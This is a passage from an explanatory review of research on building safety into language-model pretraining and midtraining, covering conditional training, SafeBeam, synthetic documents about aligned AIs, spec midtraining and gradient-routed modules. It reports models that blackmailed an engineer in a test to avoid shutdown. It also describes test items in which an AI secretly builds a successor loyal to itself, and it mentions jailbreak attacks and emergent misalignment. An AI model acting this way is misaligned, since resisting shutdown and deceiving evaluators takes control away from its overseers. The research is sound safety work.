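The experiment can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of having more feedback, because the late runs had a half or a tenth as much. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the amount of feedback. A cleaner test would give two models the same number of labelled tokens, one in the first half of training and the other in the second.

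Late conditional training was also at a disadvantage because the model had to learn two new tokens. This made both its text and its capabilities worse for about the first 100 million training tokens, nearly a third of a run with 330 million tokens of feedback.

On the other hand, even a tenth of the training budget is generous by current standards, since Olmo 3's post-training used less than one percent. But token counts are only a rough guide, because post-training uses examples that someone wrote or selected for the purpose, while Korbak and colleagues labelled ordinary web text, most of which has nothing to do with personal data.

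The omission of reinforcement learning matters more for current practice, because developers now rely heavily on it to make assistants. The team tried it on the late runs but left the results out because they were worse than those of supervised fine-tuning. The small models or the team's particular settings may explain the difference. The Alignment Forum post concedes that pretraining with feedback would probably need more data than reinforcement learning to produce something like ChatGPT. Its writers hope instead that early feedback would reduce later tuning.

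The "human preferences" in the title are also the outputs of automatic tools. The same tool labels the training text and grades the result, so a model could learn to write insults that Detoxify misses and still get an excellent score. The models are also tiny, at 1/56 the size of the 7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon*.

Scoring the training text takes little compute compared with pretraining, because the scoring model can be small. But a developer who later wants a different definition of toxicity has to label the text again and repeat the pretraining, whereas an attached guardrail needs only a new training run of its own. As a compromise, a reader of the post suggested testing the reward by fine-tuning models first and using it in pretraining once it works. Korbak doesn't expect early feedback to be enough on its own. The thesis compares alignment methods to layers of a wedding cake,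 with fine-tuning, prompting and reinforcement learning built on top of the preferences from pretraining.

### Labels in other pretraining runs

Other researchers have tried similar labels. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), published at about the same time, adds toxicity information to the training text as either a raw score or a plain-language instruction. Google used control tokens to reduce toxicity in PaLM 2. Korbak and colleagues mention that this worked well with only a fraction of the text labelled, but according to *Dolma* (2024), Google's account gives too little detail to reproduce the method.

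Labels can help make a model's output less toxic even if they don't mention safety. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on text labelled with its source. Prompting one of these models with the address of English Wikipedia made its output less toxic. The same prompt also worked on a model with standard pretraining, but less well. Ordinary pretraining evidently teaches a model something about which sources contain polite text, and the labels make that knowledge easier to use.

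### Rewriting the web

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Pretraining*, "Safety cannot be bolted on; it must be built in." They train models with 1.7 billion parameters, about fourteen times as many as Korbak and colleagues' models have, and they change the training text as well as labelling it.

In the first step, two classifiers give every document a safety score from 0 (harmless) to 5. The team uses the higher score because it would rather flag a harmless page than miss a harmful one. Such classifiers can make strange mistakes. Llama 3.1-8B, which the team tried and rejected as a scorer, gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

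The treatment then depends on the score:

- Text with a score of 0 stays as it is.
- For scores from 1 to 3, a language model rewrites the text to keep the facts and explain what is sensitive about them. A web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
- For scores of 4 and 5, a model turns the text into dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and the other speaker refuses, gives a reason and, where possible, offers an alternative.
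- A model also turns these dialogues into articles about the ethics of the request, which the team calls moral education.

The rewritten text alone exceeds 100 billion tokens. Harmful subjects therefore appear throughout pretraining, but mostly in passages that show how to handle them.

### Harmfulness tags and SafeBeam

The team also marks unsafe text with a harmfulness tag, a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content". It inserts the tag at random positions amounting to 5% of the text's length and never puts it in safe text. The model learns to predict the tag as it does any other token, so it should give the tag a probability of around 5% in clearly unsafe text and almost zero in clearly safe text. This probability provides a continuous estimate of how harmful the text is, without a separate probe.

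SafeBeam uses this estimate while the model writes. It is a version of beam search, a method that keeps several partial replies going at once. At each step, SafeBeam extends every partial reply with several likely tokens and checks how probable the tag would be as the next token after each candidate. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability, then keeps the most likely of the rest.

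Suppose a user asks how to make a poison, and the search has room for two partial replies:

| Candidate | Probability of the reply so far | Probability that the tag comes next |
|---|---|---|
| "Mix the" | 0.40 | 4% |
| "First, take" | 0.30 | 3% |
| "I can't" | 0.20 | 0.2% |
| "Please call" | 0.10 | 0.1% |

Ordinary beam search would keep the first two. SafeBeam discards them and continues with "I can't" and "Please call".

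SafeBeam's rule is relative, so it always discards half of the candidates and keeps the rest. It can therefore lose good replies to harmless questions, and it still keeps harmful candidates when all of them are harmful. It also computes one extra prediction for each candidate, which slows generation.

### What each ingredient contributed

After pretraining, Maini and colleagues trained every model, including the baseline, to follow instructions, using data that included ordinary safety examples. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The attack success rates below all measure how often a model complied with harmful requests after that fine-tuning.

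| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus harmfulness tags | 8.4% |

The full recipe cut the rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. The difference already existed before instruction training, when the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model completed 11%. The average score on general benchmarks hardly changed (42.8% with unfiltered text, 42.9% with all the new data except the tags), although the GSM8K score fell from 7.0% to 4.7%.

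The paper attributes the largest gain to moral education, but its own figures show a fall of 5.1 points for that step, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues. These figures don't isolate each ingredient's effect, because the team added the ingredients one after another and later ones had less left to improve. The tags produced the largest fall, 11.6 points, but they also make SafeBeam possible, which changes how the model generates its replies. Training data may therefore not account for all of the last step's gain.

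Training only on safe text gave the worst result. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model which has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Korbak and colleagues had strong results from filtering, but on a different test. A model that has read few insults will seldom write one unprompted, but to refuse a harmful request it must recognise the harm, and filtering removes many of the texts from which it could learn to do so. But the difference of five points is small and comes from models of a single size. Filtering may still be the right choice for a developer who wants the model to lack a dangerous skill altogether.

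Maini and colleagues also tested adding the tags later. A model with standard pretraining that saw the tags only in instruction training had an attack success rate of about 30%, compared with about 8% for the model that had them from the start. They treat this as proof that late tags are superficial. But the late-tag model was also pretrained without the rewritten text, the refusal dialogues and the moral education. Late tags lowered the rate by about 9 points from the standard model's 38.8%, while early tags lowered it by about 12 points from 20.0%. Early tags still gave a much larger proportional reduction, but their advantage is smaller than the gap between 8% and 30% suggests. A fair comparison would add late tags to a model pretrained on the full set of safety data.

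*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on timing. It finds that SafeBeam works best when pretraining includes tags from the first token, although ordinary decoding often benefits from a later start.

### A judge during pretraining

Maini and colleagues rewrite documents before training begins. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) uses a finished assistant model during training. The method splits the training text into a passage and the 128 tokens that follow it. If those tokens are unsafe, the assistant model writes a safer version, and the new model may also write its own continuation. Another finished model compares the candidates, and the new model trains on the winner.

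The passage stays unchanged even when it is unsafe, so the new model is trained to continue safely from a bad beginning. It couldn't learn this from documents cleaned from start to finish.

Tan and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch in four ways. They scored the models' safety and used a large model to compare the models' writing with that of an ordinary pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter model.

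| Training from scratch | Safety score | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 85.2 | 1.3% |
| Safer rewrites, no judge | 96.7 | 1.6% |
| Judge picks the original or the rewrite | 96.4 | 5.3% |
| Judge picks the model's own text or the rewrite | 97.5 | 32.4% |

Rewriting alone produced 11.5 of the 12.3 points of improvement in safety. The judge's main contribution was better writing.

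The safety scores should be read with some caution because text can be safe without making sense. The model trained on original text scored 85.2 for safety but lost nearly every comparison, and the ordinary pretrained model that beat it scored only 76.9. In another experiment, a model trained on its own continuations with no judge ended up producing strings of meaningless but safe words and symbols.

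The method also depends on another model's late safety training. The rewriter and the judge began as an ordinary assistant model, whose safety judgments came at least partly from post-training. Any blind spots in those judgments can pass into the new model from the first token.

Tan and colleagues' results don't show the much larger gains they expected an earlier start might produce. When they applied the method to a model that had already finished pretraining, its safety score reached 91.1, compared with 75.5 after further standard training on the same data. That gain of 15.6 points is larger than the 12.3 points they got when training from scratch. But the two experiments used different training objectives, and the model that had finished pretraining produced 16 continuations of each passage instead of one, so the comparison doesn't show that starting late is better either.

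## The case for shaping the model late in pretraining

A developer who adds safety data from the first token has to repeat all of pretraining to try a different dataset, and can't use an existing base model. Supporters of a third position avoid both problems by adding the data in the last part of pretraining. They agree that safety has to shape the model's own weights before post-training starts, but they think this is early enough. By then the model has learned enough language to interpret the safety data, and it hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant.

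### What a base model expects an AI to do

Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI, such as news reports, safety research and fiction about machines that turn against people. When a developer tells a base model that it is an AI assistant, the model continues the text based on how this writing describes AIs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call the resulting mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour the model's alignment prior. They suspected that descriptions of misaligned AIs make models more misaligned, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

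To test this, they pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model had the ordinary mix. For another, a blocklist removed most of the text about AI, taking out about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two kept the ordinary text and added documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's added documents and well in the other's.

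Other language models wrote the documents in forms such as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. Each document describes a choice an AI faces, the action it takes and why it avoids the alternative.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. For the 2,671 questions based on articles, essays and podcasts, the team generated documents about similar scenarios. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

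| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. A model given both treatments chose the misaligned option about 4% of the time.

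The ordinary model's 45% is close to the 50% that guessing would give. The team asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50%. The ordinary model had the strongest bias of this kind. Training on web text may therefore have left it with little preference either way until the documents about well-behaved AIs gave it one.

### Adding the documents at the end

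Tice and colleagues also tried adding the good documents later. They included them only during midtraining for one model. For another, they took the ordinary model after midtraining and trained it on 1 billion more tokens, half from the synthetic documents and half from the midtraining data. They call this the final 1% of base-model training, although 1 billion tokens is closer to 0.2% of the total.

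All the models then had the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference tuning. The table shows misaligned choices on the article questions. For the last column, the models also had a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| When the model saw the documents | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the prompt |
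|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Last 1 billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

With the prompt, the model trained on the documents throughout chose the misaligned option 9% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The documents therefore reduced misaligned choices well beyond what post-training achieved alone.

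The model trained on synthetic documents only at the end of pretraining did almost as well as the one trained on them throughout, with one-eleventh of the synthetic text. Their results were 15.2% and 13.2%, a difference about as large as the variation from rewording the question. This is the best evidence that developers can leave safety data until the end of pretraining.

But the effect of adding documents late also faded more. Post-training raised the rate from 0.9% to 15.2% in the model that saw the documents only late in pretraining, and from 9.2% to 13.2% in the model that saw them throughout. Tice and colleagues attribute such rises to a mismatch in the data. The safety examples in post-training mostly concern toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas the synthetic documents concern deception and power-seeking.

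The midtraining-only model complicates the case. Without the prompt, it kept only about half the benefit of including the documents throughout training, even though it saw the same synthetic data as the last-minute model. One possible reason is that the documents made up about 1% of the midtraining text but half of the text in the final stage. The final stage also restarted the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. A developer who adds safety data late still has to choose how concentrated it should be and how much other training should follow.

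Bad examples also had more effect when they came late. Base models made misaligned choices 51% of the time when documents about misbehaving AIs were spread throughout training, 67% when the documents appeared only in midtraining, and 74% when they appeared at the very end. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned option only 27% of the time, less often than the ordinary model. The two late models still chose it about 45% of the time. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on bad behaviour early may represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to correct.

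Adding the documents late also reduced capability less. The average score on seven tests was 49% for the ordinary model, 45% with documents throughout and 47% with either late start. With documents throughout, scores dropped by 11 points on both ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, while the late models lost 6 points on MMLU. Some of these changes may be noise, because the team could afford to train each model only once. A complete run took about 20,000 GPU hours, or roughly $35,000 by their estimate, while adding the documents late required only a short extra run on an existing model.

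### What the multiple-choice questions leave out

Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and the ethical choice is obvious in these questions. The 6.9-billion-parameter models couldn't handle more realistic tests with tools and long contexts. Their post-training also did not include the reinforcement learning that developers now use to teach reasoning.

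The ordinary model is also a weak baseline. Tice and colleagues gave the same test to Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, which was not trained on their documents. Without a system prompt, it chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, the same rate as their last-minute model. Olmo 3 had far more training of every kind, so the comparison can't show which part of it helped. But special documents are evidently not the only way to reach a low rate on this test.

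The effect was also narrow. The documents hardly changed the base models' scores on the Big Five personality traits, and post-training removed most of their effect on traits such as psychopathy. The documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, begins to misbehave in unrelated situations.

Some of the same researchers later worked on that problem directly in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses midtraining to teach a model a made-up token, so that later fine-tuning on risky advice ties the bad behaviour to the token. The model behaves better under an ordinary prompt, but when the token appears in the system prompt, misalignment rises to about the level of a model without the protective documents. The method therefore limits when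 the bad behaviour appears but doesn't remove it.

A test on a stronger model supports the suspicion that the original effect stays close to its training data. Korbak, who had argued for training on preferences from the first token, is the first author of OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The team compared three versions of a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Two were trained on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, one using those about well-behaved AIs and the other using those about badly behaved AIs. The third skipped this step. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which included no safety data.

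On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than in the original work. On five of seven chat tests, the good and bad documents led to similar scores. The good documents led to better results on a blackmail scenario, and the bad ones on a test of concern for human well-being. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

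On the chat tests, models trained on either kind of document did at least as well as models trained without them. OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents may help by making alignment a more prominent topic, however the AI in the story behaves. If so, the model isn't simply copying the AIs in its training text. The experiment tested only one collection of documents and left out safety post-training, so it doesn't rule out better results from other documents or a fuller pipeline.

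### Starting partway through pretraining

Sam and colleagues used Maini and colleagues' rewritten text, refusal dialogues and harmfulness tags to test how timing affects a model's handling of requests for harmful help. They pretrained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. Three models began receiving this material after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. The fourth never received it and trained only on text that a classifier had rated safe, as the 20% and 60% models did until the material was introduced.

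The best starting point depended on what the team measured.

| Measure | Best start |
|---|---|
| Safety of the base model, ordinary decoding | 20% or 60% |
| Safety after instruction training, ordinary decoding | 20% or 60% |
| Safety after fine-tuning on school mathematics, ordinary decoding | About 20% |
| The same three measures with SafeBeam | 0% |
| Resistance to optimised attacks, ordinary decoding | No clear difference |
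| Resistance to optimised attacks, SafeBeam | 20% or 60% |
| Linear separability of safe and unsafe text | 0% |
| Average capability | 0%, by a small margin |

In the optimised attacks, a program searches for text that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Training on safe text alone worked poorly, as it did in Maini and colleagues' work, and produced the least safe base model under ordinary decoding.

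Sam and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the advantage of waiting. A model trained on safety data before it has learned language well may learn shallow rules, such as refusing when certain words appear. If the model already has stable concepts, it can connect the same data to them, and the result may be harder to undo with later fine-tuning. They didn't test this mechanism.

SafeBeam works well only if the probability the model assigns to the harmfulness tag tracks real harm. Starting at the first token of pretraining gives the model the most practice predicting the tag.

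The tag also helps to explain the results on linear separability. The team trained linear probes to tell safe web text from unsafe web text. The earlier the start, the better the probes did, but the effect was small without the tags and much larger with them. A transformer computes the score of each possible next token from its last hidden state h as

score(token) = w · h,

where w is a list of weights belonging to that token. The tag's score is therefore a linear function of h. Training the model to predict the tag in unsafe text and not in safe text comes close to training a linear harm detector inside the model, and a probe on the last layer can then find much the same direction.

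Early tags help a developer who plans to attach a probe later, because they make it easier for the probe to distinguish safe from unsafe text. But the model whose activations best separated the two did not produce the safest text under ordinary decoding. Unless SafeBeam used that separation, the model could still produce more harmful text than one that represented harm less clearly.

The experiment varies the amount of safety data along with the timing. A model that starts on the modified mix at 0% of pretraining trains on it for all 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20% and 240 billion for a start at 60%. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data didn't consistently produce safer models, so the amount can't explain everything. That rules out more always being better, but there could still be a best amount, which the models with a later start happened to come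 closer to. Giving every model the same number of safety tokens at different times would separate the effect of timing from that of amount.

The results also only partly support waiting until midtraining. Even the 60% start leaves two-fifths of pretraining for the safety data, compared with about a tenth in Tice and colleagues' midtraining. The models that waited had also trained on safe text until then, while most existing base models have trained on web text, safe or not.

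### Why late feedback looked weak in 2023

Korbak and colleagues found that late feedback worked much less well than feedback from the first token, whereas Tice and colleagues found it nearly as good. The amount of late data doesn't explain the difference. The shortest run by Korbak and colleagues had about 330 million tokens with feedback, and the late runs by Tice and colleagues had about 500 million synthetic tokens.

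Those tokens contained very different text. Most of Korbak and colleagues' web text had nothing to do with personal data, and the model needed time to learn the labels. The newer documents are all about the behaviour that the test measures, and many describe nearly the same scenarios. They also use ordinary language, so the model has no new tokens to learn.

The behaviours also differ in breadth. Insults and phone numbers can appear in any kind of text, so training has to change how the model writes everywhere. How an AI should act when it is about to lose power is a much narrower topic. Less pretraining text covers it, and half a billion well-chosen tokens can outweigh what the model has already learned about it.

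The two studies also used different measures. Korbak and colleagues scored freely written text, and an early start helped most when they attacked the models with hostile prompts. Tice and colleagues had their models answer with one of two letters and didn't attack them in this way, so their test might miss a weakness in models trained late. The models in the two studies also differ in size by a factor of about 56, and a larger model may need fewer examples.

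The two results are therefore compatible. Late data seems to work well when a developer can describe the desired behaviour directly in dense, purpose-written text, and less well when the aim is to change a habit found throughout the training set. Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so we don't know how much each one contributes.

### Midtraining on a specification

A developer can't write a scenario for every situation a model will meet. In 2026, researchers therefore turned to documents that explain general principles, which the model should apply to new cases. Li, Wichers and colleagues introduced a version called model spec midtraining. A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave and why. The base model first trains on many synthetic documents about the spec, then on a smaller set of example conversations.

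Training the model on documents before chat training is meant to influence what it learns from chat training. Examples of good behaviour usually fit more than one motive. An assistant that always reports its mistakes might value honesty, or it might only want approval. According to McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Li and colleagues mainly found that documents that come before chat training can shape how the model generalises from it, and that teaching the reasons for a behaviour can help the model extend it to new cases.

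*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this simply, using models that assign crews to trading runs in an invented world. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, whose rules cover things such as a crew's skill and recent workload but not price. Others first trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both groups then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and the profit motive always led to the same choice.

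When following the charter and making a profit later meant choosing different crews, a charter-trained model with about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time, while the profit-trained version chose the profitable crew 92% of the time. Since the examples were identical, the difference must come from midtraining.

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of why this works:

odds of charter over profit after the examples = odds before × (probability of the examples under charter ÷ probability under profit).

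Suppose midtraining sets the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of the charter. Every ambiguous example is equally likely under either motive, so the ratio in brackets is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1, however many examples there are. But an example that is twice as likely under the profit motive halves the odds, so four such examples bring them down to 9 to 16. A neural network doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the prediction is roughly right. When Baines and colleagues changed just 2% of the examples to favour profit, the charter-trained model's 90% fell to 13%.

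### Stories and a constitution for Claude

Anthropic uses a similar method on its commercial models. In 2025 its researchers found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem in Claude 4 to its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat. When the model had to act as an agent with tools, it fell back on pretraining and acted like an AI in a dramatic story. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a related scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

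To change those expectations, the team generated documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have, and fictional stories about AIs that live up to it. They trained a base model on these before a round of ordinary chat training. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories didn't target blackmail or the other scenarios in the test.

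Some of the stories show an AI setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, with narration of its inner reasoning. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

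Tice and colleagues had much less success with public-domain novels rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, than with short documents about specific dilemmas. In such novels, plot and scenery take up most of the text, and the AI is often a minor character. Anthropic's stories centre on the AI's decisions and the reasons for them, and its models are also far more capable. Either difference could explain Anthropic's better results.

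The models had not fully taken on the character that the documents describe, since they gave different answers when the team asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, but Kutasov and colleagues say their methods can't replace good rewards in that stage. Anthropic has nevertheless applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

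Readers discussing *Claude is now alignment pretrained* disagreed over what to call Anthropic's method. One objected that Anthropic, unlike Korbak or Maini, had not changed how the base model itself was trained. Another replied that the company had used the same training algorithm between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and that this made the result stronger. The second reader has the better argument for shaping the model late, because a method that works on a finished base model doesn't require repeating pretraining.

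### Whether ordinary fine-tuning would do as well

If the documents work this late in pretraining, they might also work after it. When Tice and colleagues shared an early version of their results online, a reader asked them to fine-tune an ordinary pretrained model on the same documents before post-training. The reader guessed that the documents' content mattered more than their position in training, and that much of the effect came from their similarity to the test questions.

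The researchers agreed that the experiment was worth doing and gave two reasons for preferring an earlier start. The practical reason is that later fine-tuning often damages capabilities, so developers may want to keep the last steps of training for improving them. The researchers also hypothesize that a model that starts post-training with good tendencies may be less likely to pick up a bad goal early on and then hide it by pretending to be aligned, but their experiments don't test this.

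The run that added documents in the last 1 billion tokens is close to what the reader proposed, and its 15.2% largely confirms the guess about position. It also supports late training over starting at the first token. But none of the three placements comes after post-training, so the results can't show that the documents have to come before it.

Part of the apparent advantage of midtraining may come from the format of the data. Kutasov and colleagues converted their documents into questions and answers with the same content and trained separate models on each version. Models trained on the documents learned the facts of the constitution better and made up fewer details. The difference was much smaller on open-ended questions about values. The team suggests that models have already learned facts from documents, whereas chat examples full of unfamiliar facts may teach them that the assistant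 makes things up.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a larger difference when they tried to teach a model compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test after training on documents, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers. The model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had already been through post-training, which suggests that documents can help even then. But the training used about 5.1 million tokens of documents and only 0.19 million tokens of answers, so the amount of text may explain much of the gap. The advantage also disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples.

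Well-made chat data can be very effective too. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda report that chat fine-tuning gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the traits they wanted, even in situations unlike the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. The model's average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios, including blackmail, fell from 22% to about 1%.

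That rate is lower than the 19% blackmail rate after training on documents and stories, but the two figures are from different starting models and different sets of tests. Claude Sonnet 4 had already had Anthropic's full safety training, while the documents went into a base model that then had only a small amount of chat training. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The gains from documents, chat examples and reinforcement learning added up, so Kutasov and colleagues recommend using all three.

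## The case for removable modules trained with the model

Training on rewritten web text, synthetic documents or chat examples changes weights that the rest of the model also uses, so a developer can't easily remove what the model learned from them. Supporters of a fourth position think developers can avoid this by controlling which weights learn from which text. A component could then train alongside the model from the first token and still be removed cleanly at the end, so a developer would not have to choose between depth and modularity.

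The main use of removable modules is to control what a model can do. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that needs a model with knowledge of advanced virology, while everyone else gets the same model without it. Refusal training and guardrails leave that knowledge in the weights. Filtering the training data keeps it out, but each combination of subjects then needs its own pretraining run, so four subjects could require up to 16 runs.

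### Choosing which weights learn

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form, the update to a weight w is

w ← w − η × m × g,

where g is the gradient, η is the learning rate, and m is 1 if this example may change this weight and 0 if it may not. The whole network can still run on every example, so the mask affects only what the network learns from it.

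In one experiment, the team trained a model with 303 million parameters on web text, and wherever the next token was "California", they let the gradient through only one entry of the hidden state in the middle layers. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the team had applied this routing only to "California".

Cloud and colleagues remove a capability by adding spare neurons to some layers, training the model from scratch so that labelled text mainly changes those neurons, and then deleting them. They call this routing. A little further training on ordinary text repairs the damage from the deletion. They tested the method on a small model trained on children's stories, treating stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland as unwanted. When only some of the unwanted stories were labelled, routing reduced the model's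 ability to predict such stories more than filtering the labelled ones out of the training data did. When all of them were labelled, the model trained on filtered data was the hardest to retrain on the unwanted stories. Routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and this damage grew with the amount of text routed.

The damage was severe in a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, where the team routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.94 on general text, more than the 1.69 increase on hazardous biology. After retraining, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology and 0.03 above it on general text. But the team used 32 steps of varied text to repair general performance and two examples to retrain the biology, so part of the gap may come from the weaker retraining on biology.

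### Masking weights instead of activations

Cloud and colleagues had masked activations, which blocks the gradient on its way back through the network. This also alters what other layers learn, and some of the general weights can still learn from the marked text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reduced the damage by computing every gradient as usual on marked text, then setting those of the general weights to zero before the update. The method also switches off the removable weights on text that is clearly general, so that the model learns to work without them.

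Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and set aside a small part of each layer for biology. After they deleted that part, the model predicted biology articles worse than a model that had never trained on them. It also did worse on biology than a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science, but it did better than that model on the three related subjects. Filtering out whole articles probably leaves some biology in the training data because articles on other subjects contain it. The method reduced general performance by about as much as a 5% cut in training compute would.

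The team also measured how much unlabelled material leaks into the general weights. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, with 144 million tokens of the Spanish left unlabelled. After they deleted the removable weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or 0.7%. Data filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Larger models leaked less, but even the largest one tested was very small.

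### One general batch and one virology batch

In July 2026 the research company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, extended the method to several subjects at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their version gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Every feed-forward part of the transformer keeps its large core network and gains one small network for each specialist subject. For a hidden state h, the layer computes

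core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …,

where each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

The rules for running and updating the modules depend on the batch, the group of texts that the model processes in one step. The "general weights" are all the weights outside the modules, including the attention weights.

| Batch | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General text, most of the time | General weights | General weights |
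| General text, with probability p_cr | General weights and one module picked at random | Both |
| Virology text, with probability p_as | General weights and the virology module | Both |
| Virology text, otherwise | General weights and the virology module | The virology module only |

When the model trains on a batch of web pages, the general weights predict the next tokens and learn from their errors. In the main experiment, a random module also ran and learned in one out of five of these batches (p_cr = 0.2). This prepares the model to write ordinary text whether its modules are on or off.

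When a training batch consists of virology papers, the general weights and the virology module make the predictions together, so the module can build on what the general weights have learned about English and chemistry. The modules for other subjects stay off. Training always updates the virology module on the batch, but updates the general weights only with probability p_as, which was 0.5. A lower p_as keeps more of the virology in the module, but the general weights then learn less about other subjects from the papers.

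After training, the developer deletes the virology module or leaves it on.

### The compute ratio

Losses on different subjects are hard to compare, so Roland and colleagues convert them into training time. They train a baseline model on all the data and record its loss on each subject as training proceeds. The compute ratio of another model is then

(steps the baseline needed to reach the other model's loss) ÷ (steps in the baseline's whole run).

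They find the first number by fitting the curve L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−α) to the baseline's loss after s steps, then solving for the s that gives a particular loss.

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and its virology loss after s steps is 10 × s^(−0.1). Its final loss is 3.98. Another model ends with a loss of 4.27, which the baseline reached after about 5,000 steps, so the ratio is 5,000 / 10,000 = 0.5. A model with a lower final loss than the baseline has a ratio above 1.

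The ratio makes small differences in loss look large, because loss falls slowly late in training. On the same curve, a ratio of 0.6 corresponds to a loss of 4.19, only 5% above the baseline's. The ratio for a removed subject also never gets close to zero in practice, because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting English. The useful comparison is with a model that never trained on the subject.

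### Stories and specialist subjects

The first test used two million children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, their own modules in a model with 26 million parameters. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one without any of the four topics and four that each included just one of them. They also tried MaxEnt, which takes a model trained on everything and trains it further to make its predictions on unwanted topics as uncertain as possible.

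| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
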